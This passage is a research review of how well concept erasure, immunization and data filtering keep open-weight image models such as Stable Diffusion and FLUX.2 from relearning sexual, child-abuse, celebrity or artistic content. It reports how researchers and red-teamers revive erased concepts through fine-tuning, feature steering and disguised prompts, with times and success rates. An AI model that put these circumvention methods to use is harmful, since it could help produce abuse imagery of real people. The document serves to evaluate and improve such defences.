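The harmless fine-tuning results are better evidence that erasure can leave information about a concept in the weights. Portraits of ten other celebrities can't have taught the model what Andrew Garfield looks like, so that information must still have been there. The searches by Lu and colleagues support the same conclusion, because they brought erased concepts out of ESD models without any training.

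Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features that responded less to a concept after erasure. They then strengthened a few dozen of these while the model generated images, without changing its weights or the prompt. They tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and used randomly chosen features as a control. For models erased with ESD-x, the cross-attention variant, a detector found bicycles in 100% of test images and nudity in 71%, compared with 0% and 6% for the control.

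Most styles and copyrighted characters hardly came back in this test. Van Gogh's style reached 12%, Monet's 0% and Pikachu 9%. Erasure may remove these more thoroughly, or this probe may not suit them. The positive results are ambiguous too. Shi and colleagues took the values they added from the original model, and they acknowledge that the probe may have supplied some of the missing content instead of reactivating what was still there. They also reported the result from the better of two versions of the probe for each concept, and some of the "recovered" pictures contained only textures or parts of the object.

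The explanation would be undermined if an erased model took as long to relearn a concept as a comparable model that had never learned it, because erasure would then have removed something real. The comparison by Abdalla and colleagues can't settle this, because their reference model still had the concept. The explanation would also be undermined if harmless training never revived erased content. UCE nearly meets that standard for celebrities, but deliberate training brought back objects erased with it. So the explanation looks right for ESD, which most of these studies used, and less certain for erasure in general.

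Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why unrelated pictures can revive a concept. They analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model in which erasure has completely emptied the part of the weights that belongs to the concept. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in certain directions, and if those directions overlap with the emptied part, some of the push lands there. They derive a lower limit on its size:

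$$\|P_C \nabla\| \geq 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is the size of the training signal that falls on the erased concept. On the right, $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the concept. The signal is therefore strongest when the picture is mostly noise. A second result is that the weights then move furthest where the training pictures vary least, because little in the data constrains them.

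Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, which seems too strong. Their $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap across all the fine-tuning directions, so if even one direction has no overlap with the concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the formula does not guarantee any return. Real image models also aren't linear, as they acknowledge. The analysis plausibly explains how a concept might return, but UCE's results show that the return can be negligible in practice.

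### Immunization

If ordinary erasure protects only one exact setting of the weights, a developer could try to protect the settings that an attacker would reach by fine-tuning. That is the idea behind immunization. Developers usually treat it as a contest between themselves and an imagined attacker, and look for the weights that do best against the attacker's best move:

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{a \in A} H(a(\theta)) + \lambda D(\theta)\right]$$

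$\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will publish, and $A$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker might use. $H(a(\theta))$ measures how well the model draws the unwanted content after procedure $a$. The attacker picks the procedure that maximizes $H$, and the developer picks the weights that keep that maximum small. $D$ is the damage to everything else the model can draw, and $\lambda$ sets how much that damage counts to the developer. Without $D$, the developer could keep $H$ small by ruining the model so that it draws nothing.

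Nobody can solve this exactly because $A$ is so large. In practice, the developer copies the model and briefly fine-tunes the copy, as an attacker might. The developer then measures the result, adjusts the original weights to make that result worse, and repeats the process. IMMA, an early immunization method for image models, works this way.

ResAlign is a close relative. It minimises

$$H(\theta) + \alpha D(\theta) + \beta\,[H(\theta') - H(\theta)]$$

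where $\theta'$ is the model after simulated fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable importance weights. The first two terms are ordinary erasure. The bracket is how much of the unwanted ability returns. The simulated runs last between 5 and 30 steps and vary in their data and settings, so that the model doesn't merely learn to resist one of them. The whole process takes about an hour on one A100, which is cheap for a company that has just trained an image model.

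ResAlign's protection lasted much longer than the simulated runs. In the tests with harmless pictures, the rate of sexual content stayed low up to 500 steps. It also stayed at or below 0.5% when Li, Gu and colleagues taught the model particular dogs, faces, painting styles and Pokémon, and it was low on newer models such as SDXL. Deliberately harmful data is harder to resist. When they mixed explicit pictures into the training set, all the methods, including ResAlign, got worse as the share of those pictures rose. ResAlign did better than most of the others, which approached the unerased model's rate of sexual content once the share reached 20%. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible.

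GIFT alternates between training that preserves harmless content and training that damages the model's handling of the unwanted concept, without simulating an attacker. The damaging part scrambles the network's internal activity as well as its output, so that less is left to recover. When fine-tuned on Van Gogh's style, the GIFT-treated model produced noise until about step 600. It then began copying its training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a cat. This is roughly what a real loss of the ability should look like, and it differs greatly from ESD's quick recovery. When fine-tuned on explicit pictures, the treated model still gave noisy or failed images at 2,500 steps, the longest run Abdalla and colleagues show. Their evidence for this result is a set of example pictures with no rates, and they immunized against one concept at a time.

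PATRONUS combines simulated attacks with a filter built into the autoencoder, which returns a blank image for unsafe content. Unlike the original Stable Diffusion safety filter, it is part of the weights, so a user can't simply switch it off. It resisted attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 iterations, and began to fail beyond that.

All of these improve on ESD, but measuring the obstacle in training steps can make it sound bigger than it is. Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs took about half a second per step. At that rate, 500 steps take about four minutes and 2,500 take about twenty, though the times would change with other graphics cards or larger batches. Even a delay this short might be useful if someone who gets only noise for twenty minutes concludes that the model can't learn the content and gives up.

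Published results also tend to overstate how well immunization works, because the developer chooses both the defence and the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that four immunization methods, including IMMA but not GIFT or ResAlign, weaken substantially when the attacker differs from the one the developer simulated.

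### What erasure does to the rest of the model

The better erasure methods do little damage to everyday pictures. Li, Gu and colleagues compared the models by FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 16.90, ESD 16.88 and ResAlign 18.18. A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.17 to 30.26 with ESD and to 29.01 with AdvUnlearn, but only to 31.03 with ResAlign. One version of Pan and colleagues' defence did far more damage, with an FID of 47.21, and harmless fine-tuning still brought back much of the sexual content.

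Average scores like these can miss damage to concepts similar to the erased one, because most everyday prompts don't involve them. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cats, birds and three kinds of vehicle with MACE, the model drew an aeroplane with its wing on the ground. They tested only one copyrighted character because erasing more than one badly damaged the characters they wanted to keep. When they used the SDD method to erase hateful and violent content, the model could no longer draw anything usable. Erasing nudity might similarly damage classical sculpture or medical illustration, but this would hardly affect an average over everyday scenes.

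Progress since then has been uneven. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) still describes erased models as producing worse images of harmless concepts and following prompts about them less faithfully. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that adding erasure steps to be safe risks degrading the model's images generally. It also describes the usual tests as incomplete, because a model that passes with one pattern of starting noise may still produce the erased content from another, with an ordinary prompt and no fine-tuning.

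Immunization can do more damage than erasure by making a model worse at learning new subjects, an ability that users of open models particularly value. Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA impaired learning of harmless subjects as well as harmful ones, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing weights. GIFT preserved harmless learning better, but they warn that it may still harm safe concepts that look similar to the unsafe one. Nudity is a difficult case because clothed people look much like naked ones.

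### Researchers are not ordinary users

Every deliberate relearning run described here was done by researchers who had working code, a suitable graphics card and a reason to persist. The few minutes that Liu and Zhang recorded are machine time, and a beginner could easily spend longer installing software, collecting pictures or working out why the first attempt failed. No one in these studies gave an erased model to ordinary users and watched what they did when it failed to produce what they wanted.

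Harmless fine-tuning can bring erased content back without such persistence, because a user can trigger the return without knowing that the developer erased anything. But Suriyakumar and colleagues say that they tested this on academic benchmarks and in synthetic settings, and that it remains to be seen how much it matters in real deployments. A competent person can usually reverse plain erasure in minutes, but the experiments don't measure how many users would try, or how many would just download somebody else's result.

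## Laboratory experiments on filtering the training data instead

If erased content comes back quickly because the weights still hold most of it, a model that never saw the content should be harder to fine-tune to produce it. Experiments on language models mostly support this. But the most thorough experiment on image models found that filtering did almost nothing to stop people who could fine-tune the model from producing the content.

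### What the developer has to remove

Because image models can combine things they learned separately, a developer who wants to prevent CSAM has to remove either every picture of a child or every sexually explicit one. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove pictures of children, since "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations, but nobody had assessed whether this kind of filtering worked. Nichol and colleagues went further with an earlier model, GLIDE, removing all pictures of people, and then couldn't get it to draw people.

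### Image models trained without pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues first tested more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in two collections of captioned web pictures, CC3M and LAION-Face. In a sample of CC3M pictures with people in them, only 10.6% of the pictures that showed a child had the word "child" or "children" in their captions. The best method that used only captions found 58.8% of the pictures that showed a child. The best method overall, which combined a long list of words with an AI model that analyzes pictures, found 93.9%, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

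They filtered both collections with that method, which removed about 27% of each. An estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M, which started with 2.3 million pictures, and about 519,000 remained in LAION-Face, which started with 34.3 million.

They then trained a pair of models on each collection, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. The models had Stable Diffusion's design, and both members of a pair started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order, so the filter was the only real difference between them. Only the U-Net was trained from scratch. The text encoder and autoencoder were pretrained, as is usual in the industry, so the data used to train those parts of the filtered models had probably included children.

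The target was the lawful stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues picked glasses because, like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child. Raters recruited online used a seven-point scale to score how confident they were that each picture showed the target, and a picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. The table gives the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success and the average age raters gave the children in successful pictures.

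| Model | Tries, CC3M | Tries, LAION-Face | Apparent age, CC3M | Apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, with hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, with an automated search for prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | Baseline plus 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Even without fine-tuning, the worst-performing filtered model's twelve tries correspond to a 22 to 24% success rate at drawing a child wearing glasses. Sixteen minutes of fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children then removed nearly all of the remaining difference in tries. The researchers hadn't picked those pictures for glasses, so the model was mostly combining children it had just learned to draw with glasses it could already draw.

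Filtering had a more lasting effect on apparent age. After allowing for differences in style and quality, raters still judged the children in the fine-tuned models' images to be 2.6 years older (CC3M) and 3.3 years older (LAION-Face) than those in the unfiltered models' images. This is presumably because teenagers look much like the adults who remained in the data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models", which is slightly too strong if, as they think, apparent age often matters to offenders. But they report only one length of fine-tuning, and a longer run might remove the difference.

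They found no such effect for a particular child. They adapted the models to three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected, which took 36 minutes per model. Five raters from the research team's own circle then judged whether the pictures showed the right child, and their confidence was not statistically significantly lower for the filtered models. The test was small, with ten pictures per child from each model, but it weakens the case that filtering would protect private individuals, who are mostly absent from the training data anyway.

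The stand-in differs a lot from CSAM. Nearly all the pictures showed faces and many showed no body, while CSAM may show no face at all. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to produce the stand-in may differ from its ability to produce CSAM, and that researchers can't lawfully check. Their models were also small and low-resolution, each trained in five days on four graphics cards. They expect filtering to do even worse at commercial scale, because a detector with the same error rate would miss more images of children in a larger dataset, and a better model would learn more from those images. That is plausible, but they tested only two datasets, which differed in content as well as size.

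The experiment also provides little direct evidence about nudity, because the researchers never filtered it. The nearest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which still generated exposed body parts when Gandikota and colleagues tested it.

### Teaching a model something it has never seen

Because the filter missed some images of children, fine-tuning might only have strengthened what the models had learned from those images. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose something Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't have seen, a cat-like Pokémon called Sprigatito that was released in November 2022, after the model was trained. None of their prompts, including 20 detailed descriptions, produced it. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains the Spanish for "small cat", which might have helped, so they repeated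 the test with the letters of the name scrambled, and the model succeeded 85 times.

A new Pokémon is an easy case, however, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on many images of cats and cartoons, and almost certainly of other Pokémon. It had to learn little more than a new arrangement of familiar parts.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also invented ESD, instead filtered out a whole category of picture: paintings, drawings and other art. They then trained an image model on the remaining photographs, about 9 million of them. When they checked 10,000 of these by hand, they found artwork in about 70, often a sculpture or a logo in the scene. The text encoder was trained only on text, which might have mentioned Monet but included none of his paintings.

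They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings. In a study that asked 42 participants which images better matched the artist's style, 76.2% preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. At restyling existing pictures, the model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of LoRA. Ren and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion's training data contained over 191 million pictures with artwork in them, which seems to have given it little advantage.

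Filtering did help in one comparison, where another style-copying technique worked much better on Stable Diffusion than on the photographs-only model. Participants chose the LoRA results over that technique's results only 31.5% of the time. A model trained without art is therefore somewhat worse at imitating it, but fine-tuning on a few dozen paintings makes up most of the difference. For an artist who wants to stop people copying a style, filtering looks hardly more useful than erasure once the weights are public.

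### Language models resist for longer

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better result with text. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 related to dangerous biology. This removed roughly 8% of the main training documents. The resulting model did no better than chance on one version of a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and its general knowledge barely declined.

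They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training, which is also when concept erasure is applied.

The difference was equally clear after harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon made the suppression ineffective, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. If image models behave the same way, filtering could prevent concepts from returning by accident, as Suriyakumar and colleagues found when fine-tuning on portraits of some celebrities brought back other celebrities who had been erased. That would help businesses that fine-tune a model innocently, even if filtering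 didn't stop people from restoring a concept deliberately. Creţu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether filtering prevents accidental returns, because they fine-tuned their filtered models only on pictures of children.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, similarly found that filtering out medical knowledge was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result, reporting that the filtered model's advantage can vanish under a different attack set-up. The 10,000 steps are therefore a fair description of one test, but other attacks might need fewer.

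### Why images and text might differ

Training examples are much easier to find for images than for dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data could become the main bottleneck for someone trying to misuse a language model. The biology questions and papers they used belong to a collection that cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Anyone can find a thousand pictures of children or naked adults. This matters a lot outside the laboratory, but it can't explain why the laboratory results differ, because O'Brien and colleagues supplied 24,453 relevant papers and the filtered models still resisted fine-tuning.

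A better explanation is that pictures share more of their parts than facts do. A language model can't infer an obscure fact about a virus from text about cooking, but an image model can build a child's face largely from adult faces. Ren and colleagues looked for the training pictures that had most influenced some of their imitations. The top five were ordinary photographs for one image in the style of Matisse and one in the style of Lichtenstein, but all five were paintings for one in the style of Picasso. These are single examples, and such methods only estimate influence, but the results fit the finding that the model needed few paintings to learn a style.

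For language models, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but works badly for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. In other studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Drawing a nude seems to need little precise knowledge, since skin and the shape of the body appear in many pictures of people in swimsuits or sportswear. By this reasoning, filtering should protect best against content with an unusual form that doesn't appear in other pictures, but none of these experiments compared image concepts in that way.

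The measure of success also matters, perhaps more than the headline results suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of language models with up to about a billion weights. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then removal after training | Filtering plus suppression during training |
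|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of what the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted. The experiments differed in subject and model size, and also in how they tested the models. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it knows enough medicine to answer an exam question.

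The image experiment also set a fairly low standard, since raters only had to recognise a child wearing glasses. After fine-tuning, the filter still had an effect on apparent age, which is a more demanding measure. Part of the gap between the image and text results may therefore come from the lower standard for images. The image result is still just as worrying, because a recognisable picture may be all an abuser wants.

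Model size is a weaker explanation. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more capability from larger models. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and the largest one, with individual medical words filtered out, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. But that figure describes models before fine-tuning, so it may not mean that the small image models of Creţu and colleagues understate what filtering could do. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, larger filtered models needed no more medical text to catch up than small ones did. None of these studies trained filtered image models of different sizes, so the question remains open for images.

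### Filtering compared with erasure

The most useful experiment would be to fine-tune a filtered image model and an erased one under the same conditions. A literature search found no study that does this. Liu and Zhang restored erased objects in about four to six minutes, and Creţu and colleagues spent 16 minutes on their filtered models, but comparing these times can't replace the experiment because the content and training data were different and neither team was looking for the shortest run that would work. Creţu and colleagues' pairs of filtered and unfiltered models would be a good place to start. A researcher could erase the concept of children from the unfiltered model, fine-tune it and the filtered model on the same pictures, and measure both at regular intervals.

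Until somebody does, the choice between filtering and erasure depends largely on practical matters. Researchers who work on erasure usually argue that it takes less computation. *ActErase* (2026), for example, calls filtering and retraining from scratch "computationally expensive and time-consuming". This is certainly true for a finished model, since training the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours and ResAlign takes about one.

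A developer who hasn't trained the model yet needs extra computing only for the filter, and the amount depends heavily on the content. O'Brien and colleagues kept it below 1% of the computing used for training because their word list cleared more than 90% of documents without further checks. Captions are too unreliable for a word list to do the same for images. Creţu and colleagues needed 1,728 card-hours (eight A100 cards for nine days) to check LAION-Face for children, compared with 480 to train a model on it. They estimate that checking one of the billion-picture collections used for commercial models would take a single card about ten years. That is roughly 88,000 hours, more than half of what training Stable Diffusion took. Filtering nudity takes less computing because one widely used collection already came with scores for explicit content.

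Training from scratch can also take less compute than Stable Diffusion did. Ren and colleagues trained their photographs-only model in 11,432 card-hours, less than a tenth of Stable Diffusion's total. But their model matched everyday scenes less well than Stable Diffusion, so a company that wants to compete on quality would probably need more compute.

A developer can use erasure later than filtering, for example when testers discover a problem a week before release. But a company that erases a concept always has an unfiltered checkpoint that somebody could leak, a risk it could avoid by filtering from the start.

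Like erasure, filtering can damage things the developer wanted to keep, but it does so by removing whatever else is in the filtered pictures. After Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of LAION-Face, the model trained on it had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because the collection contains only pictures with faces and the people in playgrounds are mostly children. The model trained on filtered CC3M, where 58% of pictures contain no people, had no such trouble. With both collections, the prompt "mother" produced women who looked older after filtering. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised pictures. A standard measure of overall quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these changes.

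They tried to fix these problems by training again with filters that flagged fewer harmless pictures. The model trained on LAION-Face no longer made mothers look older or women more stylised. With CC3M, though, the model now had more trouble drawing playgrounds and made mothers more stylised. A developer who filters can't see such effects until after training, and may have to pay to train again to correct them. Erasure can damage related concepts just as much, but the developer can adjust it and retry the same afternoon.

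A developer can also combine filtering with suppression, as Glarou and Jaggi did in the last column of their table. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as after filtering alone. Removing the knowledge after training increased the amount needed by only about 50%. The combined method made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The 2.09 million tokens of medical text needed to catch up are also still a small obstacle, about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on. Glarou and Jaggi tested the method only on language models, so it is unknown whether it would help with an image generator, whose users can rebuild so much from ordinary pictures.

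## Pre-release tests of a model shipped with concepts suppressed

Black Forest Labs suppressed sexual content in its image model FLUX.2 before publishing any weights, had outsiders attack the model, and reported some of the results. This is closer to the decision a developer faces than most of the experiments so far, and it is the best-documented open-weight release of its kind. The results suggest that the suppression works well against people who only write prompts or upload pictures, but the testers didn't try fine-tuning.

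### The layers of protection

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion weights, in November 2025. It later added four smaller models, called [klein], with 4 to 9 billion weights. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several safeguards, which the table lists in the order they apply.

| Layer | What the company does | What happens when someone copies the weights |
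|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and known CSAM, before training | The effect stays in the weights |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Suppresses certain concepts over several rounds, for both text prompts and uploaded pictures | The effect stays in the weights until someone trains them further |
| Licence | Forbids unlawful use of the most capable models and requires filters | The terms still apply, if anyone enforces them |
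| Supplied filters | Provides programs that check prompts and pictures | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Looks for abuse and sends takedown requests to sites and businesses | Private use stays out of sight |

The second layer is a form of concept erasure, though the company doesn't name the technique. It matters more for FLUX.2 than it would have for older models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announced a model that keeps a character looking the same across several reference pictures without fine-tuning. Someone who wanted NCII of a classmate used to need a model adapted to the classmate's face. With FLUX.2, a photograph is enough to supply the face, so the suppression may be the only technical obstacle left.

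FLUX.2 [dev] and the larger [klein] models have a non-commercial licence, but the two smallest have Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Black Forest Labs expects its lightest models to be the most popular with people who run models on their own machines. When those people use the models, almost all the protection against misuse has to come from the weights.

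Users must agree to Black Forest Labs' conditions before downloading FLUX.2 [dev] from the company's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, has republished the model on the same site so that people can download it without first agreeing to the conditions. Unsloth left the weights and licence unchanged, so the suppression is intact and the copy, once downloaded, is no easier to misuse than the original. But if Black Forest Labs ever wanted to withdraw the model, it would have one more copy to get removed.

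### What the testers did

Black Forest Labs commissioned a contractor, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final checkpoints of its models, along with leading open models from other companies. The test used about 3,800 prompts designed to produce NCII or CSAM. Some were open requests, while others disguised the request or combined individually harmless features. For models that could edit pictures, the testers also uploaded images and tried, for example, to get the model to undress the person shown or make them look younger.

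People judged the output. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. Human judgement is a strength of this test. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that automatic detectors alone substantially overestimate the risk, partly because they count images that are visibly broken or no longer match the request.

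The final models produced 77 to 98% fewer violations than earlier checkpoints and less than a tenth as many as other popular open models. The lightest [klein] models did best, which is reassuring because making a model faster can make it less safe. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tested a FLUX model and a faster version trained to produce similar pictures in only four steps. A detector found nudity in 26% of the original's pictures and 33% of the faster version's.

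FLUX.2 [dev] also had a final test before release, with about 2,800 prompts. According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, the company approved the release after finding that the model resisted these attacks better than leading competing open models.

### What the percentages hide

Black Forest Labs didn't publish how often each model produced forbidden pictures. Its chart only compares each model with Hunyuan Image 3.0, the worst in the test. Suppose a rival produced forbidden pictures for 60% of the 3,800 prompts and FLUX.2 for 5% (190 prompts), or the rival for 6% and FLUX.2 for 0.5% (19 prompts). In both cases, the rival's rate is twelve times FLUX.2's. But if every attempt had the same chance of success, someone who kept trying with FLUX.2 would probably succeed within 14 attempts in the first case and 139 in the second.

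Some prompts are far more likely than others to produce an unsafe picture. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) had their own small image model draw 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and 40% did so only sometimes. A tester who draws one picture per prompt will miss many in that last group. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, the detector flagged only 26% of the FLUX model's pictures, but more than half of the prompts produced at least one flagged picture within five tries. Black Forest Labs doesn't report how many pictures Cinder drew per prompt.

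The range of 77 to 98% also combines NCII with CSAM, and text prompts with uploaded pictures. A model might almost never draw a nude celebrity from a text prompt but undress a person in an uploaded photograph much more often, and the published figures would not show the difference. Undressing people in photographs would matter most to a private individual.

Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and wrote the public account of it. The figures may still be right, but the comparison probably favored FLUX.2 [dev] over its rivals. The company had used feedback from earlier rounds of outside testing to fine-tune the model further before the final round, while rival developers presumably had no chance to train their models against Cinder's attacks. Repeated testing is a good way to repair a model, but a fair comparison would need new prompts in the final round, and the company doesn't say whether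 Cinder used any.

Comparing a model with existing open models helps in judging the marginal risk of releasing it, but this is an easy standard to meet if those models have hardly any safeguards.

### Why nobody can say which layer did the work

The earlier checkpoints presumably learned from the same filtered data as the final ones, so the drop of 77 to 98% must come mostly from what the company did afterwards. This is decent evidence that suppression adds something to filtering, at least against prompts. But the company also made the [klein] models smaller and faster between checkpoints, and it doesn't report how much each change contributed to the drop.

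To measure what the filtering did, the company would have needed a second FLUX.2 trained on unfiltered data. Friedrich and colleagues made this comparison with much smaller models, trained on about 8 million AI-generated pictures. An automatic classifier rated 1.2% of the unfiltered collection unsafe. They tested the models with 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them written to elicit unsafe pictures. Filtering reduced the share of unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%, and the share classed as nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%. Even when they removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. On harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe with or without filtering.

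These figures suggest that filtering alone is a modest safeguard, but they can't be applied to FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), published to comply with a California law, mentions filtering harmful and illegal content only in general terms. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no list of data sources. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the filtering or check how thorough it was.

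Comparing FLUX.2 with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of each layer either, because the models differ in their data, their design and how well they draw people. No set of prompts can measure the effects of the licence and the monitoring, because those depend on how people behave after release.

This matters to a developer who can use only one of the layers, and to anyone trying to predict the effects of fine-tuning, which may undo filtering and suppression at different rates. A company that only wants to know whether its finished model resists prompts can ignore it.

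### Other tests from 2026

A literature search found no independent test that repeats Cinder's comparison. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally test for CSAM or NCII, so they measured broader categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, including FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein], according to the first version of their paper. Across all the models, the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rate for nudity stayed flat while the rate for self-harm climbed, which fits with developers filtering sexual content and neglecting the rest. Part of the overall rise may also be due to newer models following prompts more faithfully, including prompts for unsafe pictures. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing for the research, so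 the study isn't an independent check on the company.

FLUX.2 could do well on Cinder's test and badly on a broader one. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a company that targets only illegal content can release a model that is safe under its own policy but unsafe under a broader one.

Alice, a company that sells safety testing, published a summary of its ViSAFE Bench in November 2026. It tested 14 image models with 1,510 adversarial prompts, and half of all the outputs were unsafe. That average doesn't show whether the models performed similarly or some were much safer than others. Alice is also not a neutral judge of FLUX. Its *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) lists Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, as a client for whom Alice wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts. The paper does support part of Black Forest Labs' account,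 because Alice found that checkpoints from before the safety training were susceptible to prompts for NCII and other sexual images.

Academic tests offer some better methods, though they covered older or different models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) switched off all external filters on seven open models before testing them, which is the right approach for weights that people will run at home. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) had people rate how realistic the pictures looked. They rated 63.3% of the safe pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the predecessor of FLUX.2 [dev], as clearly realistic, but only 30.9% of the harmful ones. Counting violations gives a convincing fake the same weight as an obvious failure, although the convincing one is likely to do more harm to the person it depicts.

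### Adding fine-tuning to the test

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects people to need more skill, data and computing power to get around its safeguards than they would with other models. Much of the value of suppressing concepts in an open-weight release depends on this prediction.

The relearning experiments on Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev give good reason to doubt the prediction. FLUX.2 might resist relearning for longer, since it combines filtered data with several rounds of suppression. FLUX.2 [dev] is also so large that its model card suggests compressing it and running the text encoder elsewhere just to generate pictures on a high-end gaming card. But its size would slow fine-tuning even if the company had suppressed nothing, and the smallest [klein] models have only an eighth as many weights.

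Tests should also cover fine-tuning on harmless images, which can make a filtered model less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model for 20,000 steps on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had rated safe. The share of its output that was unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and only 1,000 steps raised it by about as much. The effect may be smaller in everyday use. Han and colleagues tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face and found that many modified versions kept some of their safety, though some that looked harmless were high-risk.

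A release test could measure how much the suppression slows down retraining by comparing the checkpoint the company plans to publish with one from just before the targeted fine-tuning. Testers would train both on the same pictures and record how long each took to reach a given rate of forbidden output. If the earlier checkpoint took 20 minutes and the final one 25, the suppression would have added five minutes. If the final one took ten hours, the suppression would be a serious obstacle for a hobbyist. Only the developer can arrange this comparison, because nobody else has the earlier checkpoint.

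The testers would need a stated budget of pictures, training steps and hours on a named graphics card. One budget might be an hour on a gaming card, to represent a hobbyist, and another might be a day on a rented server, to represent someone more determined. Lawful pictures of consenting adults could stand in for illegal content. The tests should also include LoRAs. The testers should not be the people who designed the suppression, since defences can weaken against attacks their designers did not foresee.

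A pre-release fine-tuning test takes a manageable amount of compute. Friedrich and colleagues used about 235 card-hours for seven of their long fine-tuning runs, although a model the size of FLUX.2 [dev] would need more. The published results should include absolute rates for each kind of harm and input, measured over several tries per prompt.

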